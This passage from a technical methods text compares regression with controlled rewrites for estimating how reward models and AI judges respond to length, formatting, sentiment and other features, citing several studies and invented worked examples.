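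In another test, they varied how often helpfulness and complexity occurred together. They drew 11 sets of responses from HelpSteer in which the share of complex responses that were helpful rose from 50% to 100%. The reward model was the same throughout, so the effect of helpfulness should have been the same. The difference between the mean scores of helpful and unhelpful responses grew as the correlation rose, while the estimates from rewriting stayed nearly constant. A regression on both labels might also have separated the two effects in most of these sets. But in the last set every helpful response was complex and every unhelpful one was simple, so no regression could have separated them, while rewriting still gave an estimate.

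Reber and colleagues then applied the method to several leading reward models. Comparing raw means gave much larger effects than double rewriting for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller ones for sentiment. They suggest that the length bias reported for reward models may be mainly an artefact of raw comparisons. One of the models, from NCSOFT, was designed to correct several biases of an earlier one, including length bias, but they estimate that the improvement is smaller than it first appears.

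The raw comparison has no control variables, so it corresponds to the slope of 0.63 in the invented example, not the 0.45. Reber and colleagues didn't test a regression with several features, so their results show that a difference of means can be badly wrong, but not how much of the error a regression with formatting, tone and other features would have removed.

For their double rewrites, Reber and colleagues report separate averages for responses that originally had the feature and for those that didn't, and the two can differ substantially. For example, if a reward model stops rewarding extra length after 400 tokens, lengthening short responses raises the score, while shortening very long ones may not lower it. Both averages would be correct, and the overall average would depend on how many responses of each kind were in the sample.

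### Regression and edits on the same model

A fairer comparison applies a regression and a set of edits to the same model. *CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022) provides a dataset for this, but for models that predict the star rating of a restaurant review, not for reward models. People rewrote 2,299 original reviews as if one aspect of the visit had been different, either the food, the service, the ambiance or the noise. In a simplified version of one example, "excellent lobster" becomes "terrible lobster" while the decor stays excellent and the waiter stays rude. With the edited versions, the dataset has 15,089 texts.

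For each edit, Abraham and colleagues compared the actual change in the model's output with the change that various explanation methods predicted. One method takes the difference between the model's mean outputs for reviews with and without, say, good food. Another fits a logistic regression of the model's output on the labels for all four aspects, much like a regression of reward scores on several features. They report that most of the methods they tested could not beat a simple baseline. One baseline was the model's output for a different original review with the same four labels as the edited one.

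This test is demanding because it scores the predictions for individual edits. Two edits can both change the food from good to bad, but one may produce a mildly disappointed review and the other a furious one. A regression on the labels alone can't predict that difference, even if its average effect is correct. But the test is also easier than one on reward models, because the four labels cover much of what a restaurant rating depends on, so the regression omits less than one that predicts reward scores from length and formatting.

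*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu et al., 2026) compared observed differences with edits on actual reward models. Language models read two responses to the same prompt and proposed features that might explain why the reward model scored one higher. The researchers then added each feature to the lower-scored response and removed it from the higher-scored one. When GPT-4o proposed the features for the reward model from the typo test, adding the feature raised the score in 45.6% of cases, removing it lowered the score in 43.5%, and both happened in 35.6%. When smaller models trained on the results of such edits proposed the features, both edits had the expected effect for 44% to 48% of them.

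Editing a feature that distinguishes the higher-scored response often doesn't change the score as expected. For about 18% of GPT-4o's proposals, the rewrite worked in one direction but not the other. The feature may matter only in some responses, or one of the rewrites may have changed something else. Some features could also have passed both tests by luck, because the tests check only the direction of the score change, and a rewrite nearly always moves the score a little.

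### Why SEAL's two tests can't be compared directly

Revel and colleagues also combined regression with rewriting in their study of reward models. They instructed a small language model, Mistral 7B, to rewrite a random 1% of the preference data (about 1,600 pairs), changing only the vocabulary and grammatical structure and keeping the meaning and intensity of every sentence. The later reward model scored the human-preferred reply higher in 74% of pairs before the rewriting and in 71% afterwards.

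To find out which changes were responsible, Revel and colleagues labelled the rewritten texts for helpfulness, harmlessness, coherence, eloquence and sentiment. Focusing on texts whose helpfulness and harmlessness labels had stayed the same, they used a logistic regression to predict whether the reward model agreed with people before the rewriting but not after. Only sentiment was statistically significant. The odds of losing agreement were 1.13 times as high when the preferred reply became less positive, and 1.12 times as high when the rejected reply became more positive.

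The rewriting test measures whether agreement is lost, not how much the score changes, so its result does not necessarily contradict their regression of reward scores, in which eloquence had a coefficient of 0.81 points. If the preferred reply leads by 2 points and loses 0.81 because it has become less eloquent, it still leads, and the test shows no effect. If it leads by 0.1, almost any change can reverse the order. The result therefore depends on how close the original scores were as well as on what the reward model rewards.

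The rewriting also didn't target any one feature, so eloquence and sentiment changed only as a side effect of the paraphrase, or because the labeller labelled nearly the same text differently. The test has much less power than the main regression because it uses a hundredth of the pairs. Revel and colleagues could have made the two analyses more comparable by regressing the change in score on the changes in the labels, using the same rewritten texts.

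### Longer, shorter and reformatted answers for AI judges

Researchers have run more controlled tests on AI judges than on reward models, partly because anyone can send a judge a pair of texts. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, tested five judges from 2024 and 2025. In 50 pairs, a language model had expanded an answer to about 2.8 times its length with elaboration but no new facts. In other pairs, the same content appeared once in Markdown and once in plain prose. The table shows the share of verdicts for the longer or formatted version minus the share against it, so 0 means no preference and 1 means that it always won:

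| Judge | Expanded answer | Markdown |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

Three of the judges preferred the longer version, and Claude Sonnet 4 seemed to prefer the shorter one. Its result of −0.12 is a margin of six pairs out of 50, which could be chance unless most of the other verdicts were ties.

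Soumik also made 25 pairs in the opposite direction, by cutting complete answers to about 40% of their length. The difference in length was similar to that in the expanded pairs. All five judges preferred the complete version, in 88% to 100% of the pairs. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the longer text in 96% of these pairs, but in the expanded pairs it chose the longer text slightly less often than the shorter one. The cuts removed content and the expansions added hardly any, so the two tests measure different effects. The result of a regression on ordinary answers would depend on how much content longer answers usually contain.

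Two human annotators didn't share the judges' strong preference for Markdown. On 30 of the formatting pairs, they chose the formatted version 57% of the time on average, compared with 73% to 97% for the four judges other than GPT-4o. With so few pairs, 57% is compatible with no preference. The test changed headings, lists and other formatting together, so its result corresponds to the sum of several formatting coefficients in a regression, not to the coefficient of lists alone.

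Some tests vary length by changing the chatbot's instructions instead of editing its answers. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, asked two language models for concise, ordinary and detailed answers to 406 medical cases. An AI grader checked the answers against lists of points that physicians had written. Scores, which could not exceed 1, rose by 0.058 for every additional 1,000 characters. Zhao and colleagues point out that the instructions changed both length and content, and a detailed answer has more chances to include a listed point. The increase therefore doesn't show that the grader rewards padding.

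Length can also distort tests of other features. *JudgeBiasBench*, the set of tests in *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026), measures whether judges favour answers that cite authorities or have a certain emotional tone, among other things. For every test except the one on length, it uses only pairs in which the rejected answer is at most twice as long as the better one. This excludes extreme cases, but an answer twice as long as the other could still win because of its length.

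Judges may also give a different verdict when they see the same pair again. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) therefore counts only the changed verdicts in excess of those expected by chance. Across twelve bias tests, the median judge among five language models from 2026 changed 9.7 more verdicts per 100 than expected by chance. The paper also requires this excess to be above a margin, such as 5 in 100, before it calls a judge biased. With a very consistent judge, even a few changed verdicts are statistically significant, so a significance test alone would find bias almost everywhere. A reward model normally gives the same text the same score every time, so its scores don't have this noise.

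### Regressions on edited responses

An analyst who has edited responses doesn't have to choose between the two methods. The analyst can measure every feature before and after each rewrite and fit:

change in score = constant + β₁ × change in length + β₂ × change in lists + … + error

This is the subtracted equation for pairs, applied to two versions of one response. The constant is needed here because it absorbs whatever a rewrite does to the score regardless of its instructions. With the invented editor, whose polish adds 0.1 points to every rewrite, lengthening a response by one standard deviation raises its score by 0.57, and shortening one by the same amount lowers it by 0.37. A regression on the change in length gives a constant of 0.10 and a slope of 0.47, the same result as rewriting twice. If every rewrite lengthened the text by the same amount, the regression couldn't separate the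 polish from the effect of length, so the edits have to go in both directions or differ in size.

Adding the change in lists to the equation lowers the coefficient of length from 0.47 to 0.35, because the coefficient no longer includes the effect of the lists that the editor adds. This works only if the number of lists added varies between edits that increase length by the same amount. The remaining error of 0.15 comes from completeness, which the analyst still can't measure. This error is smaller than the 0.25 in the regression on ordinary responses because this editor adds less content than longer responses normally contain.

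*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) analyses a related design mathematically. In that design, a language model reverses one randomly chosen property of an answer at a time, and a regression relates the changes in reward to the properties, with a limit on the total size of the coefficients so that most are zero. The analysis allows for interactions between pairs of properties but assumes that changing a property that truly matters leaves the superficial ones unchanged. That assumption is doubtful for completeness and length, because adding a missing step to an answer about bicycle repair makes it longer.

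The other combined design varies several features independently, as with the short and long answers with and without lists that could remedy collinearity. Besides separating the features, it shows whether the effect of one depends on another. Suppose a reward model gives these scores to four versions of an answer:

| | No list | List |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 0 |
| Long | 0.2 | 0.8 |

An analyst who added lists only to short answers would find no effect, and one who added them only to long answers would find an effect of 0.6. A regression on all four versions (short and long, with and without lists) gives lists an average effect of 0.3. Adding the product of length and lists to the equation recovers both results.

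A feature is easiest to vary independently when it is outside the text. *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026) gave AI judges the same documents with different labels at the end of the filename, such as "_v2" or "_from_Catherine", so length, content and style stayed fixed. Even so, the effects of the labels often varied from one document to another. The part that was the same across documents made up 57% of the variation in label effects for OpenAI's Sol and 62% for Google's Argon, but only 19% for Anthropic's Sonnet. For Sonnet, a label's average effect is therefore a poor guide to its effect on any one document.

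### Finding the cause of a disagreement

When a regression and controlled pairs give different results, the analyst should first check that they measure the same thing. One may be in points per 100 tokens and the other in points per rewrite, or one may concern scores and the other verdicts. They may also average over responses differently. In the earlier example with a coding prompt and an essay prompt, adding 100 tokens to an answer of each kind would give an average effect of 0.5, while the pooled regression gives 0.1. Both figures are correct, and fitting the regression to the same responses that the editor rewrites removes the difference only if the analyst also uses the same weights.

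The next step is to predict each pair's score difference from the regression, using all the features that actually changed. In the invented example, the editor added one standard deviation of length and 0.4 of lists. The two-feature regression predicts a gain of

0.45 × 1 + 0.30 × 0.4 = 0.57

but the actual gain is 0.47. The two methods seemed to agree when the analyst compared 0.45 with 0.47, and they disagree once the calculation includes the lists. The missing 0.10 arises because the regression expects longer responses to be 0.5 standard deviations more complete, while the editor made them only 0.3 more complete.

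Testing several kinds of edit helps identify why the regression's prediction differs from the measured change in reward. For an edit that adds length but no lists, the regression predicts a gain of 0.45, which is right if the new words add the usual amount of content and too high if they are padding. If the gap depends on what the new words contain, that suggests the regression has left out some aspect of content. A gap that varies with the response's original length suggests that the effect of length is nonlinear, as with the reward model that stops rewarding length at 400 tokens.

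The pairs may also be flawed. The analyst can test the editor by asking for a rewrite that leaves the feature unchanged. If the score changes anyway, the editor is changing something else that affects it. Reber and colleagues use a similar check. They compare the scores of the original responses with those of the second rewrites, which should match the originals in sentiment or length. In their example the two sets of scores differed noticeably, so the single rewrites could not have been true controlled pairs. Passing this check doesn't prove that the edits change only the feature, because the check can't detect content that the editor adds in one rewrite and removes in the other.

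Sometimes the pairs show a larger effect than the regression, possibly because the feature is measured noisily. With the unreliable list measure described earlier, the regression gives lists a coefficient of 0.18, while adding lists by hand would raise the score by 0.30. An omitted property that tends to accompany the feature and lowers the score would have the same result, as when longer answers contain more mistakes. The analyst can tell the two apart by having people relabel some of the responses, because better labels raise the coefficient only if noise was the problem.

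If the cause is still unclear, people can write a small number of pairs by hand and check each other's edits, as in the restaurant study. Fifty carefully written pairs won't give a precise average, but for the invented reward model they would easily distinguish an effect of 0.20 from one of 0.45, because nearly everything else that affects the score cancels within each pair.
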